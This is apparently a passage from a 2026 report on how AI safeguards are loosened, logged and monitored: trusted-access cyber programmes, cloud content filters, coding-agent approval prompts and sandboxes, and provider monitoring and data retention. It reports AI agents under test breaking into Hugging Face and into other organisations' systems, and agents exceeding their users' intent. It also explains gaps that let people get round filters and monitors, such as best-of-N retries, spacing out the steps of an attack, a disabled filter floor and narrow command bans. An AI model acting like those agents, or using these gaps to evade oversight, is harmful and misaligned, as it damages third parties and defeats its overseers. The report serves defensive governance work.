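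In another thread on the forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company reported that OpenAI refused their first application even though they had passed the identity check. Anthropic's programme had accepted the same person immediately. OpenAI's support staff said they had no way to pass the case to anyone else.

Under OpenAI's published rule, support staff cannot override a verification decision, grant access or explain the checks behind a result. A rejected applicant can sometimes try again, but the new attempt goes through the same process. An appeal would let someone with the power to change the decision review the reasons for it.

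Anthropic says it may review, narrow or withdraw access at any time "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. It does not promise advance warning on its programme page. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence. The form for reporting false positives lets people who still have access get particular blocks reviewed, but it is not an appeal against losing access.

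Immediate suspension makes sense when a company suspects theft, because a warning would give the thief time to finish. Explaining the checks in full could also teach dishonest applicants how to pass them. Neither reason justifies refusing a human review once the account is closed. Such a review is especially justified if the company itself made the mistake, as OpenAI did in August.

### The defenders' complaint

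In July 2026, refusals by AI models hampered an emergency investigation at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI models under test had broken into its systems and carried out more than 17,000 recorded actions over a weekend. Investigators needed to analyse the attackers' commands, exploit code and control servers. According to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026), commercial models refused to process the material because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

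The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. They ran it on Hugging Face's own machines, which also kept the attack data and any stolen passwords away from an outside provider. Bianco (2026), who works at Cisco's security research arm, Talos, writes in *The safety penalty* that the switch delayed the response, and argues that most companies would have fared worse because they lack Hugging Face's experience with open-weight models.

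Bianco's "safety penalty" is the time defenders lose when a safeguard meant for the general public blocks legitimate work. Attackers don't lose this time, he argues, because they can choose an open-weight model that rarely refuses or remove the refusals from one that refuses more often. He also thinks open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning that once made the restrictions on commercial models worth tolerating. He advises security teams to track how often their models refuse and to keep a less restricted model ready.

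The evidence for the complaint is strong when the task is understanding an attack. Hugging Face did its analysis with a model that anyone can download, so the refusals slowed the defenders without keeping a dangerous ability from anybody. The argument is weaker for writing new exploits. Android Central reported that Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on exploit tests and scored 100% on one of them. If the strongest commercial models still have a large lead at such work, their safeguards withhold an ability that attackers can't easily get elsewhere.

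OpenAI's June terms already offered approved customers more precise safeguards for malware analysis, so Diana Kelley, the security chief at Noma Security, went too far when she told SecureWorld that no leading provider offered incident responders a verified way around the safeguards. But Hugging Face joined OpenAI's programme only after the attack. The harder problem is that a company has to apply before it needs the access, because even Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access is a long wait during a break-in.

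Both companies now list incident response among the permitted uses of their lower tiers. OpenAI also answers the complaint more broadly, arguing that the danger depends on the user as well as the model. It says that broad access with safeguards can exist alongside less restricted access for people it has verified, and that it is not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It designed GPT-5.4-Cyber partly to reduce refusals of ambiguous security questions, which some of its partners had complained about in earlier models.

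This answers the complaint only for defenders who can pass the vetting. In April, OpenAI named Cisco as an early participant in its programme, and Bianco published his criticism in August.

### Who is left out

Large companies were well represented from the start. Of the 17 organisations OpenAI named in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), eight were large banks or investment firms. OpenAI also promised $10 million in credits for its models, partly because many organisations have no security team on duty around the clock, but the first four recipients were security specialists. Smaller organisations may benefit from the recipients' work on shared software, but this doesn't give them access.

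Small testing firms can apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access without a well-known accreditation. They need to have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with recognised certificates and provide a recent contract, report or client reference. A skilled tester who works alone can't qualify this way because the firm needs two. Small companies on Anthropic's Team plan can get only Defense Access, which applies to every user in the organisation, so they can't limit the relaxed model to the people who need it.

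Companies without security staff usually hire an outside firm, so they depend on the rules for client work. OpenAI bars ordinary Daybreak customers from such work and directs them to a partner programme launched in June. Anthropic accepts applications from firms whose own staff run the model and give clients a finished report or repair. It also accepts some defensive products that keep clients from directing the model, but not yet products that let clients write their own prompts.

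Anthropic now loosens restrictions for independent researchers more than OpenAI does, whereas in April the opposite was true. An individual with Defense Access can use Mythos 5.2 with looser safeguards for defensive work. An individual with Daybreak Blue gets fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on Astra or the GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 models, because those require an employer with Red approval. OpenAI says it is working to extend the looser safeguards on Astra to Blue users.

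Foreign users, including honest defenders, can fail to qualify because of where they operate or what the government there might do, and evidence about their own conduct cannot change that. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region, and the FIDO Alliance reported that the company was tightening restrictions on high-risk organisations and jurisdictions. Anthropic considers the laws where an applicant operates, the risk that somebody will divert the model to another use and the risk that a government will force the applicant to hand over access. It is also more cautious about companies that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

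## What can a business customer switch off on its own?

A business customer can loosen many safeguards without joining a trusted access programme. Some are defaults in the model's behaviour, which the customer can override with a written instruction. Others are filters on a cloud service or settings in a coding agent, and the customer's administrators control most of these.

### Defaults that an instruction can change

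OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), every rule in the document and every instruction the model receives has a level of authority. When two of them conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority. OpenAI ranks above the deployer, who ranks above the user.

Neither deployers nor users can override the hard rules. Most of these rules prohibit behaviour that could contribute to a catastrophe, cause direct physical harm, break the law or undermine the ranking itself. For example, a hard rule applies to requests for help making a bomb, however the deployer has written its prompt. Extra rules protect users under 18.

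Most of the rest are defaults. The model may adjust its tone or style based on context alone, but it should drop its defaults on truthfulness and objectivity only when somebody explicitly asks. A company that trains debaters could therefore tell the model to argue one side of every question. OpenAI has promised never to use its own system prompts to intentionally compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT, but this promise doesn't cover what other companies build.

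The Model Spec describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave, usually up to three months ahead of what they do, so a deployer needs to test whether an override works. OpenAI can also change a default that a customer's product relies on. In August 2026, OpenAI clarified how models should handle false premises and removed some guidance written for older models, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

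Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution, which it also uses in training. It describes three parties that Claude serves: Anthropic, the "operators" who build products on its developer interface, and end users. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the only rigid rules are now a set of absolute prohibitions called "hard constraints". Otherwise, Anthropic wants Claude to apply broad principles with judgement. Anthropic may also give Claude more specific guidelines, for example on cybersecurity requests, and wants Claude to put these ahead of general helpfulness.

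Both companies fix some limits and let deployers adjust many others. A deployer can probably predict OpenAI's limits more easily, because each rule in the Model Spec has a published level. With Claude, more depends on how the model judges an instruction in context.

No instruction of this kind turns off a separate classifier.

### Who can lower a cloud filter

Microsoft, Google and Amazon all offer filters that customers can adjust, but only Microsoft insists on approving the largest reductions itself.

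**Microsoft.** A 2024 tutorial that survives as Telkom University's *Content filtering with Azure AI Studio* describes a default filter that blocks content it rates as medium or high severity and lets low-severity content through. At that time, customers needed Microsoft's approval even to block only high-severity content. Microsoft has since dropped that requirement, but customers still need its approval to turn a filter partly or fully off.

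Microsoft considers applications for that approval only from customers and partners that have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme, which is likely to exclude many small companies. It may also reject an application. In *Modified Content Filtering form rejected*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, nonplasmic (2025) reported that the company had turned down a request to remove the filters completely, although they were causing "constant problems". If Microsoft allows a customer to modify abuse monitoring, it stops human review of that customer's flagged prompts and answers.

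**Google** offers adjustable safety settings for its Gemini models. It also offers a separate filtering service, Model Armor, which applications use through templates, or saved sets of filter rules. Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings* explains how a company can set a minimum, or "floor", for these templates across an organisation, a folder of projects or one project. Once a floor is in place, nobody can save a less strict template.

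But a project's own settings take precedence over those above it. An administrator can inherit the organisation's floor, replace it with a custom one or disable it, which leaves the project with no minimum. Replacing the floor can also weaken protection by accident. If a folder requires a filter for malicious links and a project sets a custom floor to catch jailbreaks, the project could lose the link filter requirement.

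Changing a floor requires a specific administrator role or equivalent permissions, so a central security team that wants to keep its minimum in place has to withhold those permissions from project staff. The team also has to check the enforcement mode, because Model Armor can detect violations in Gemini traffic without blocking them.

Customers of Amazon's Bedrock service build their own filters, or "guardrails". Amazon's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes four filter strengths for each of six categories of content. *None* lets everything through. *Low* blocks only content that the classifier rates as harmful with high confidence. *Medium* also blocks content rated harmful with medium confidence, and *high* also blocks content rated harmful with low confidence.

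Amazon's scale measures how sure the classifier is, while Microsoft's measures how severe the content is. A classifier could be highly confident that a calm description of a stab wound is violent, yet the description could rate low for severity, so the same text might fail Amazon's filter and pass Microsoft's.

Amazon's console defaults to medium strength for five categories and high strength for attempts to manipulate the model, according to *AWS > Bedrock > Guardrail > Settings* by Turbot, which sells cloud management software. Datadog, a monitoring company, warns in *IAM customer managed policies should enforce Bedrock Guardrails at runtime invocation* that callers can bypass existing guardrails unless the customer's access rules require one.

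Amazon has added two ways for a business customer to require a guardrail. The older one, announced in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces policy based enforcement for responsible AI* (2025), is an access rule that rejects any call that doesn't use the specified guardrail. Since April 2026, a customer's central team has also been able to impose a guardrail on every account in the company, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* says individual accounts cannot modify it. If an application also uses its own guardrail, both apply and the stricter setting takes precedence, so a team can add restrictions but cannot cancel the central ones.

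The central team can still leave gaps by exempting particular models or by trusting callers to tag which parts of a prompt need checking. A caller could then leave harmful text untagged. AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026), written for a preview version, tells administrators to prevent this by setting the tag option to "ignore". But its sample policy sets the option to "honor", so an administrator who copied the sample unchanged would leave the gap open. Even a correctly enforced filter can miss harmful content. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) says that guardrails block up to 88% of it.

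| | Default | Who can lower it | Provider approval | Central minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's content filter | Blocked medium and high severity as of 2024 | Any customer can change thresholds | Required to turn a filter partly or fully off | Microsoft's approval rule limits every customer |
| Google's Model Armor | No floor until the customer sets one | Staff with permission to change floor settings | Not required | Available, but a project can override or disable it |
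| Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails | No guardrail on a call unless the caller or an administrator applies one | Staff with permission to edit the guardrail or its enforcement | Not required | Available, and individual accounts cannot modify it |

Microsoft's approach protects the public better against a careless customer, because someone outside the customer's business reviews the decision. But a small customer with a good reason to turn a filter off may have no way to apply. Amazon's central enforcement suits a company with a competent security team, but it doesn't stop the company's leadership from turning the filter off.

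### Approval prompts and sandboxes in coding agents

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can edit files and run commands on an employee's computer. An approval prompt makes the agent wait for permission before it acts. A sandbox limits the files and network addresses that the agent's commands can reach. Both are modular safety constraints. Employees have a reason to turn off the prompts, which interrupt their work.

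Claude Code has a "bypass" mode that skips approval prompts. In this mode, Claude Code still prompts for approval before deleting the user's home directory or everything on the machine. Anthropic advises using the mode only in isolated environments where the agent can't do damage. *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml*, a guide from the security company PromptArmor, says the command sandbox is off by default, so an employee who turns on bypass mode without changing that default has no command sandbox and almost no approval prompts.

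Administrators can prevent this with managed settings, which take priority over an employee's own settings. Anthropic describes a simple version in which the administrator writes a settings file, places it in a system directory on each machine and checks on one machine that Claude Code has loaded it. The file can forbid bypass mode and make Claude Code ignore employees' own permission rules. The other controls Anthropic lists include turning on the sandbox. Administrators can make these choices without Anthropic's approval.

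The hard part is applying the policy to every session. A company can deliver managed settings from a server, through its device management system or in a file, but by default Claude Code uses the highest-ranked source and ignores most settings in the others. Suppose a company has a file that forbids bypass mode and later adds a server policy that only chooses a model. The server policy outranks the file, so the ban on bypass mode stops applying. Claude Code gives no warning, although its status command lists the source it skipped. Administrators can avoid this by configuring recent versions to merge the sources.

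Which policy applies also depends on where a session runs. A session on Anthropic's cloud doesn't read a policy file on the employee's laptop. Cowork, an agent in Anthropic's desktop app, runs on Claude Code but doesn't fetch the server policy from the company's admin console. A company that uses both cloud sessions and Cowork therefore needs to set its policy in more than one place.

A rule can also be too narrow. Anthropic gives the example of a ban on `curl`, a common program for transferring data over the internet. The rule matches the command as Claude writes it, so it misses the same program under its full path, `/usr/bin/curl`. Anthropic recommends limiting network access in the sandbox, because that limit doesn't depend on how the command is written.

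For Codex, administrators list the settings employees may choose. In an example from OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, the list permits one approval policy, "on-request", and two sandbox modes, one read-only and one that can also write in the project's workspace. Companies on Business and Enterprise plans can distribute these requirements from OpenAI's servers to the command-line tool, the app and the code editor extension. If OpenAI later added a riskier mode, a list like this should exclude it automatically, whereas a ban on Claude Code's bypass mode covers only that mode.

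### What a record of the change should hold

A reviewer can reconstruct a settings change from a record of who made it, when they made it, and the old and new values. To judge whether the change was legitimate and should still apply, the reviewer also needs the reason, the approver's name and an expiry date.

Amazon's logging service, CloudTrail, logs settings changes by default. According to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*, customers can use it to find out who made a request, when, from which IP address and what they asked for. Customers can view recent events without setting anything up, but to keep an ongoing record they have to create a "trail" that saves the events to storage.

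The request should show the new value, but an investigator may need an earlier log entry or a saved version of the guardrail to find the old one. AWS's sample entries have no fields for an approver, an expiry date or the reason for a change, though none of them records a settings change. A company should therefore plan to keep those details in its own change-request system.

Security software can help match logged guardrail changes to approved change requests. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Guardrail Deleted or Weakened* describes an alert that searches the log every five minutes for successful attempts to delete or change a guardrail or its enforcement. An investigator then checks whether the change had an approved request and whether the person had the authority to make it. Elastic also recommends letting only a few administrators make such changes. This is practical because AWS separates permission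 to edit a guardrail from permission to use one, as its *Set up permissions to use Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* shows.

The alert doesn't distinguish tightening a filter from loosening it, so it will also flag harmless updates. More seriously, it searches only for Bedrock events. Administrators attach company-wide guardrail policies through a different service, AWS Organizations, so detaching one there would not trigger the alert. A company that relies on these policies needs another alert for that service.

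A log of settings changes is separate from a log of what the filters did. AWS does not record individual guardrail decisions by default and charges extra to record them. Even with that log on, an event that involves several guardrails doesn't show which one made which finding. An administrator who wants to know whose filter blocked a request would need the more detailed trace that Bedrock can return with the answer.

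Google's instructions for floor settings likewise include an option to log prompts, answers and filter results. These logs show how people used the model, but not who lowered the floor. At Microsoft, a customer has to apply to turn a filter off, which creates a record the customer doesn't control. The rejected forum user's application, for example, had its own number.

The consultancy Classmethod's *I thought about how to determine organizational settings for Claude Enterprise* reports that Anthropic's Compliance API, which gives business customers activity records, omits some Claude Code commands and file accesses, and it recommends combining several logs. A company that distributes managed settings as a file can also keep the file in version control, software that stores each revision with its author and date. If the company requires a second person to approve revisions, the software can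 also record the reason for each revision and who approved it.

### A hospital's violence filter

Suppose a hospital's emergency department uses a model on Bedrock to summarise trauma notes. The hospital's security team enforces one guardrail across all accounts, with the violence filter set to medium. The filter keeps blocking notes about stabbings and assaults, so doctors have to write those summaries by hand.

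In a sound approval process, the department first collects examples of blocked notes and removes the patients' details. The security team then tests the notes with the violence filter set to low. They may still be blocked, because the low setting blocks anything the classifier confidently identifies as violence, which may well include a plain account of an assault. If they are, the team tests them again with the violence filter off and every other filter on. It also sends violent requests unrelated to medicine to see how many the model still refuses because of its training.

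The head of the department requests the change, the hospital's clinical safety lead approves it, and a security administrator makes it, to keep these duties separate. The hospital's lawyers check whether the change affects any indemnity, a provider's promise to cover certain legal claims.

Adding a looser guardrail to the application would achieve nothing, because the stricter central one would still apply. The security team instead has to change the central policy for the account that runs the application. Amazon allows different policies for different accounts, so if the trauma application has an account to itself, the rest of the hospital keeps the violence filter. The hospital's record might look like this:

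| Item | Entry | Where the hospital keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Person | The security administrator, by name | CloudTrail |
| Time | 3 December 2026, 14:10 | CloudTrail |
| Old value | Violence filter at medium | Saved version of the old guardrail |
| New value | Violence filter off for the trauma application's account | CloudTrail and saved version of the new guardrail |
| Reason | Medium blocked 38 of 200 test notes; low still blocked 31 | Change request |
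| Approver | The clinical safety lead, by name | Change request |
| Expiry | 3 March 2027 | Change request, with a scheduled task to restore the filter |

The expiry date means the hospital has to review its decision. By March, the application may have new users, or a better classifier may be able to tell a medical note from a threat.

On Microsoft's cloud, the hospital could first set the violence filter to block only high-severity content, which should not need Microsoft's approval. If the filter still blocked notes, the hospital would have to apply to turn it off. The hospital would not also need to request a change to abuse monitoring, because it is the filter that blocks the notes.

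A worse path is much quicker. Suppose the same department uses Gemini on Google's cloud, and Model Armor's floor settings are blocking its notes. A programmer with permission to change floor settings opens the project and selects "Disable". The notes go through, so the doctors stop complaining. But the hospital's chatbot for patients runs in the same project and relied on the same floor settings to catch jailbreaks, so it loses that protection too.

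Nobody outside the project approved the change, and nothing will reverse it when the programmer moves to another job. The hospital could have prevented this by reserving the permission for its security team and giving the chatbot its own project.

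## Who keeps the records of how a model is used?

The hospital's log of settings changes could show that an administrator turned off a violence filter, but not what staff then asked the model to do. Somebody would have to keep the prompts and answers to show that. The developers of the strongest models want this record kept for a time, because some misuse can be seen only by looking across many requests. Many of their business customers don't want an outside company to hold it. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each designed a system to satisfy both sides.

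### What a single request hides

Suppose a thief copies a payments company's API key. The thief asks the model to explain an error message from a login page, write a script that sorts server names and summarise a configuration file. The company's own programmers ask for such things every day, so a classifier that reads each request alone has little reason to block any of them. The account as a whole looks quite different, as these invented figures show:

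| | Before the theft | After the theft |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | Weekdays, 8 am to 7 pm | The same, plus every night from 1 am to 5 am |
| Volume | About 400 requests a day | About 6,000 requests a day |
| Systems named in requests | The company's own | The company's own and those of 30 other businesses |

A provider counts requests for billing, so it can see their hours and volume without storing any text. But a new overnight job at the payments company would change both in the same way as theft. The names of other businesses' systems point much more clearly to theft, and they appear only in the prompts. A monitor that kept only the counts would either miss cases like this one or raise many false alarms.

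Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that the company has seen misuse involving stolen business credentials, and that this is difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

Repetition is another warning sign. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt in the hope that one will work. If a classifier stopped 99.5% of attempts, and each attempt were independent of the others, an attacker who sent 500 versions would still have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995^500 ≈ 0.92). But 500 near-copies of one harmful request are easy to spot when viewed together.

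Requests that are harmless separately can also be worrying together. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in a later one about remote access or what security tools can detect. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a real operation that targeted roughly 50 organisations, which Anthropic documented in September. An AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions, so a reviewer who saw only one session could easily have missed the larger attack.

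Cross-session monitoring therefore needs some kind of memory, as Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). It is less clear how long that memory must last. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, Anthropic argued for storing data for "a meaningful period of time" without showing why this should be 30 days. Whatever the period, a patient attacker can try to space out the steps of an attack so that records of the early steps are deleted before the last one.

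### The 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring that all prompts and answers on its Mythos-class models, which include Fable, be kept for 30 days. The rule applies on every platform that offers the models, although traffic sent through Amazon Bedrock or Google's Agent Platform stays in Amazon's or Google's cloud, respectively.

Only customers with zero data retention had to change anything, because Anthropic already stored conversations from consumer accounts and businesses on standard terms. Some of these records last much longer than 30 days. According to Anthropic's *Visibility*, a guide for business customers, Claude Enterprise keeps conversations by default until the customer or its staff delete them.

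By default, no Anthropic employee can read the traffic that the company retains under the 30-day rule. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation in limited circumstances, for example when an automated system flags it for possible harm. A log records each time they do so, and the reviewers cannot alter or suppress it. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. Eligible customers can add their own encryption keys and receive audit logs of access. In June, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* referred customers to a technical white paper on these controls.

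The controls did not satisfy many regulated businesses. Anthropic says customers generally understood the security argument but found it hard to let another company hold their data. They would have had to notify their own customers, update contracts and check that the new storage met their internal rules. In Europe, they also had to consider the General Data Protection Regulation. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* calls retention by the provider "awkward to sign off" under that law and the rules for health and financial records.

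Using an outside human reviewer was a further problem. Some businesses hold drug-safety reports or unpublished financial information that only certain people may see, and law firms hold confidential communications with clients that legal privilege protects. An outsider who opened such a file could put the customer in breach of its duties, even with a good reason for opening it. The customers' own security staff often already have the training and clearance to review this material.

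In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the retention rule would be unpopular and could harm its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". It still considered retention essential for catching attacks that span several requests.

OpenAI did not follow, and on 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing, a monitoring system meant to let it keep offering zero data retention on its most capable models. The Wall Street Journal saw this as a bid for Anthropic's unhappy customers, according to The Next Web. The next day Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, posted that his company was working on monitoring inside customers' own infrastructure, according to The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data*.

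Anthropic announced that system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September, after designing it with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Help Net Security cautions that these customers were a self-selected group of large buyers, so smaller companies may have different needs.

### Two ways to monitor without reading

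Under OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, a customer with zero data retention keeps its prompts and answers on infrastructure it controls. OpenAI says in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that it is also developing an option to store them on its own servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. In both cases, automated systems examine related requests together. If they find a problem, the customer receives a full alert and OpenAI receives only the category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. OpenAI's staff cannot open the content, but the customer may choose to share some of it, for example to appeal.

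Enterprise Frontier Safeguards sends a customer's traffic to storage in the customer's own cloud account. The customer sets the encryption keys, access rules and audit logs, and neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer. When the monitoring system detects a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team can collect these cases from its storage or feed them into its usual alert software. Pogorelec reports that Amazon and Google operate the safeguards on their own managed services, so the data stays within their environments.

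Software cannot find a pattern in text it cannot decrypt, so in both systems the customer has to let the monitor read its content. The privacy promise is that no employee of the developer will read it. Withdrawing the monitor's permission would presumably stop the monitoring, but neither company explains in its announcement whether the customer could then keep using the model.

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
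|---|---|---|---|
| Where the data sits | With Anthropic or the cloud host | With the customer, or on OpenAI's servers in a planned option | In the customer's cloud account |
| Who holds the keys | The provider, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer | The customer |
| Who runs detection | The provider's automated systems | OpenAI's automated systems | Anthropic's automated systems, or the cloud host's on Amazon's and Google's managed services |
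| Who sees a flag | Anthropic | The customer in full; OpenAI sees category and severity | The customer; accounts differ on whether Anthropic gets a signal |
| Who may read content | A few Anthropic reviewers, as well as the customer | The customer and anyone it chooses to share with | The customer and anyone it chooses to share with |
| Who can suspend the account | Anthropic | OpenAI, using the signal | Anthropic, if it learns of the misuse |

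The last column assumes that a customer turns on every option. Anthropic lets customers choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review. A company could therefore store the traffic itself and still leave it open to human review by Anthropic, so knowing that a company uses the product is not enough to tell who can read its data.

The phrase "zero data retention" also needs careful reading. A copy of the traffic still exists under Anthropic's system, and a thief could steal it or a court could demand it. Popular AI's *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (2026) distinguishes between where a compulsory copy is kept and whether it exists. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* advises buyers to ask whether a provider also keeps metadata and safety signals, and which countries'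 authorities can reach the servers. OpenAI keeps images flagged as apparent child sexual abuse material for staff to review, even for customers with zero data retention, because US law requires the company to report such material.

### What customers can use now

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards entered public beta in late November. Eligible customers can use it on Anthropic's developer platform, Amazon's cloud and Google's cloud. Support for Microsoft's Foundry service is planned.

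Kommersant's *Anthropic разрешила клиентам хранить данные в собственном облаке* (2026), a Russian summary of a Bloomberg story, reports that customers must keep the data for 30 days and that Anthropic's software scans it every 15 minutes. That is quick for a security team, but an AI agent can do a lot between scans. If the roughly 17,000 actions in July's attack on Hugging Face were spread evenly over a 48-hour weekend, there would be about 90 in each 15-minute interval.

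OpenAI planned to start rolling out Private Safety Processing and publish a technical white paper in September. Searches in early December found neither the paper nor a launch announcement, although either may exist. Some customers appear to have the system, because OpenAI's November terms for GPT-6 Cyber require projects with zero data retention to set it up. Bloomberg had named Microsoft and Databricks among the early testers, according to The Next Web. Without technical details, outsiders cannot check OpenAI's main claim, which is that the system can trace patterns across requests without anyone at the company reading them.

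From September, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable with zero data retention while they waited for the new system. Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits this exemption to customers' internal business applications and certain products built on Claude whose makers have agreed terms with Anthropic. The real-time classifiers stay on, and Anthropic may withdraw the exemption, including in response to misuse.

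For these customers, Anthropic temporarily gave up the protection it had called essential in August. If someone had stolen a key from one of them, classifiers would still have checked each request, but nobody would have reviewed stored requests as a group. Protection could be even weaker for approved security customers with an exemption, because their classifiers are looser. Limiting the exemption to selected customers reduces the risk that a customer is malicious, but it does little against theft, since large regulated companies are attractive targets.

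### When the customer ignores the alert or is the attacker

Alerting the customer works best when the customer is the victim. The payments company would want to know about the stolen key and could cancel it at once. It could also quickly tell whether its staff had started a new overnight job, while an outside reviewer would have to guess.

But somebody at the company has to read the alert. Help Net Security tells security chiefs that "the alert queue is now yours to staff". If the system flags the theft early on Saturday and the security team returns on Monday, the thief has most of the weekend to act. A large bank probably has people on duty, but many smaller companies don't, and they may also lack the skill to investigate a Safety Case that contains no prompts.

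A customer might also understand an alert and prefer to keep quiet. Both companies want their monitors to catch AI agents that go beyond what their users intended. If a company's agent breaks into a supplier's database while trying to finish a task, the company has evidence that its own software harmed someone else. Telling the supplier could lead to a lawsuit, and the supplier may never discover the break-in on its own.

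The arrangement is weakest if the customer is a front for criminals. An alert sent only to the criminals would not stop the attack, and it would show them which patterns to avoid. They would first have to qualify for the system, and the classifiers would still check each request. But when OpenAI and Anthropic vet a business, they can verify that it exists more reliably than they can verify what it intends. The classifiers are also least useful against an attack made of ordinary-looking requests, which is why cross-session monitoring is needed.

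It is unclear whether Anthropic would learn of such an attack. Anthropic wrote in its September announcement that flags "go directly to the customer and their people take it from there", but Kommersant reports that Anthropic also receives a signal about possible threats, without the text. If it does receive that signal, Anthropic could at least suspend the account or ask for an explanation. Otherwise, it would have to rely on blocked requests and complaints from victims.

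OpenAI's design handles this case better because OpenAI receives a signal and can act on it, but the signal gives it little to go on. Either a criminal or a licensed testing firm could trigger a severe alert about network intrusion. OpenAI can invite the customer to share the content, but a criminal could refuse or send only the harmless parts. A law firm might also refuse, to protect privileged material. Suspending every customer who refuses would force honest customers to give up their privacy to keep their access, while never suspending them would let guilty customers keep theirs by staying silent.

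The 30-day rule avoids this problem by letting an Anthropic reviewer open the flagged conversation. Gogia told CBINEWS in August that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the case and the provider to keep the alert. Under its new system, Anthropic can no longer view the content directly. If the system also sends Anthropic no signal, the company has moved further from outside oversight than OpenAI.

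A customer who controls the storage could also delete or alter a damaging conversation before an investigation. As a partial remedy, the provider could keep a cryptographic hash of each record, which is a short code calculated from its contents. The hash would not reveal the text, but it would no longer match if somebody changed the record. It could not be used to recover anything the customer had deleted. Neither company mentions this measure in its announcement.

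### Who can inspect the records

Customers or auditors could use confidential computing and remote attestation together to confirm that the developer doesn't read customers' content and that only the approved monitor processes it. Confidential computing runs software in a protected part of a machine that even the machine's operator cannot read. Remote attestation produces cryptographic proof of which software is running there.

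In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali argues that such techniques give stronger guarantees than a written policy and can support safeguards without making routine human access the default. Tetali leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, but OpenAI's August preview does not specify whether Private Safety Processing uses these techniques. The talk also lists appeals, security incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges. Updates are a problem because a monitor has to change as attackers do, and someone then has to check that each new version is as private as the last.

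Independent researchers are beginning to examine the monitors themselves. OpenAI says in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. Such an assessment might show that a monitor misses attacks spread over several weeks. Investigating what a particular customer did with a model is a separate task.

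An outsider conducting that investigation generally needs the customer's cooperation or a legal power to demand the records. Examiners already inspect how banks operate, and they may find it easier to get records from a bank's own cloud than from Anthropic. A software start-up usually has no such examiners. Even if a statute requires it to keep records, that duty alone would not let a victim read them.

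A neutral reviewer could reduce the conflict between privacy and accountability. The reviewer would be bound by confidentiality and would open the content only if a severe alert went unanswered or the customer disputed a suspension. Law firms would still need to protect privileged files, perhaps by having a lawyer remove them first. In Anthropic's announcement, the president of a banking security group said that eight of its members helped Anthropic define "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look". Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic included an independent reviewer in the system it announced.

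## What happened when developers and testers switched safeguards off?

Developers and outside testers often switch off a model's safeguards to find out how much damage it could do. In July 2026, three organisations running such tests learned that AI agents had attacked real people or companies. All three had the authority to remove the safeguards but did not replace them with enough other protection. They also had records of what the agents were doing, which nobody acted on in time.

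### Why testers need the filters off

If a tester asks a model for an exploit and a classifier blocks the request, the tester learns that the classifier works, but not whether the model could have written the exploit. A developer that relied on such results could badly underestimate what a model can do, and a thief might later run that model without the classifier. Evaluators therefore measure ability with a reduced-safeguard configuration, a version with one or more safeguards switched off, and test the ordinary version to measure what the public can get from it.

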